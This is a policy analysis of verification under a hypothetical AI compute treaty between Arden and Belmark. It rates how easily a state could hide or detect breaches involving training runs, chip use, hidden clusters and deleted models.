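The table rates each claim on costs, evidence and timing under the treaty between Arden and Belmark. Claim D has two rows because its rating depends on the number of hidden chips.

| Claim | Cost of hiding a breach | Cost of finding it | Lasting traces | When a breach pays off | Whom the structure favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a run has started or taken place | High, because Belmark must forge most of a transcript | Low, because Arden repeats a few intervals | Checkpoints and published hashes | After the rest of the run, months later | The verifier |
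| B: a declared run matches its description | High for false FLOP figures, low for a little extra data | Low for FLOP, high for data | Checkpoints, but little sign of small additions | At the end of the run | The verifier on size, the party in breach on small additions |
| C: known chips did nothing undeclared | Moderate, because the chips must seem to do permitted work | High at first, then moderate once equipment is in place | None, unless chips or taps keep records | After 58 days with 5,000 chips, or two years with 400 | The verifier for large diversions, the party in breach for small ones |
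| D: no undeclared chips, if 100,000 are hidden | Very high | Moderate | A large site, purchases and many witnesses | After three days for 10²⁵ FLOP, or months for a frontier model | The verifier |
| D: no undeclared chips, if 400 are hidden | Low | Very high | Few | After two years | The party in breach |
| E: the prover has deleted a model | The price of a drive | Close to unlimited | None | At once | The party in breach |

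Claim A favours the verifier most. If half the intervals in Belmark's transcript were false, repeating five at random would expose at least one false interval 97% of the time, and an honest Belmark can clear itself with the same test. Arden's position is stronger if hashes must be published on the day of signing, and tolerating a few faulty intervals hardly weakens it.

The advantage shifts to Belmark if it denies a secret training run and destroys the records, although a run that lasts months gives witnesses many opportunities to come forward.

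For claim B, Belmark would have to falsify a lot of computation to hide a run that was far too big, but it could add a little undeclared text almost unnoticed, even if the treaty made it commit to its dataset before training. A tolerance for small discrepancies would prevent false alarms from rounding errors, but it would also give a cheat room to add forbidden data, so it suits a limit on FLOP much better than a ban on particular data.

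Claim C favours the party in breach until Arden has installed taps or other instruments, because a chip in use looks much the same whatever it is doing. Once they are in place, the larger the diversion, the more Belmark has to falsify. The treaty could add a duty to account for every chip-hour, making a large unexplained gap itself a breach. Arden would then not have to prove that the missing hours went to training.

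An agreed tolerance makes an even bigger difference. At a site with 100,000 chips, a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP over two years leaves room for an error of only 0.4%. If the treaty set the limit at 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly the size of GPT-6 Astra's training run on the earlier estimate, Arden could tolerate an error of almost 24%. Compute accounting might be that accurate, but Belmark would be free to train much more powerful models.

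For claim D, spreading the same computation over more time does not automatically help a cheat. Suppose a site with 5,000 chips has a 1% chance of discovery each day, which adds up to a 44% chance over 58 days. A site with 400 chips would need two years to do the same computation. If its daily chance of discovery were proportionally lower, at 0.08%, its total chance over those two years would also be 44%. Belmark gains by using fewer chips only because a small site is disproportionately hard to find.

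A duty to declare every cluster gives Arden more time, because an unlisted warehouse is then a breach from the day the chips arrive, and an inspector only has to see that they are there. Without the duty, the warehouse is not a breach until Belmark breaks the training limit there, and Arden has to find out what the chips are doing. Harack and colleagues add that the more money and skilled people a country puts into declared chip production, the less it has left for secret production. Raising the training limit to 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP would also help, because Arden could then tolerate about 24,000 hidden chips instead of 400 and concentrate on sites that satellites and witnesses have a reasonable chance of revealing.

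Claim E favours the party in breach on every measure in the table. A duty to register every copy would help only with future models. Tolerating a percentage of remaining copies makes no sense, because one copy can be used to make any number of others. Any tolerance Arden allowed would have to be for a certain amount of use instead.

It could also try a heavier penalty. If a hidden copy has a 5% chance of being discovered, and Belmark can benefit from it before then, the penalty would have to be more than 20 times the gain. A penalty that large might deter Belmark, but it would also make a false accusation ruinous. If somebody else had stolen Heron years earlier and the stolen copy turned up after the treaty, an honest Belmark might be unable to prove that it had not kept the copy itself.
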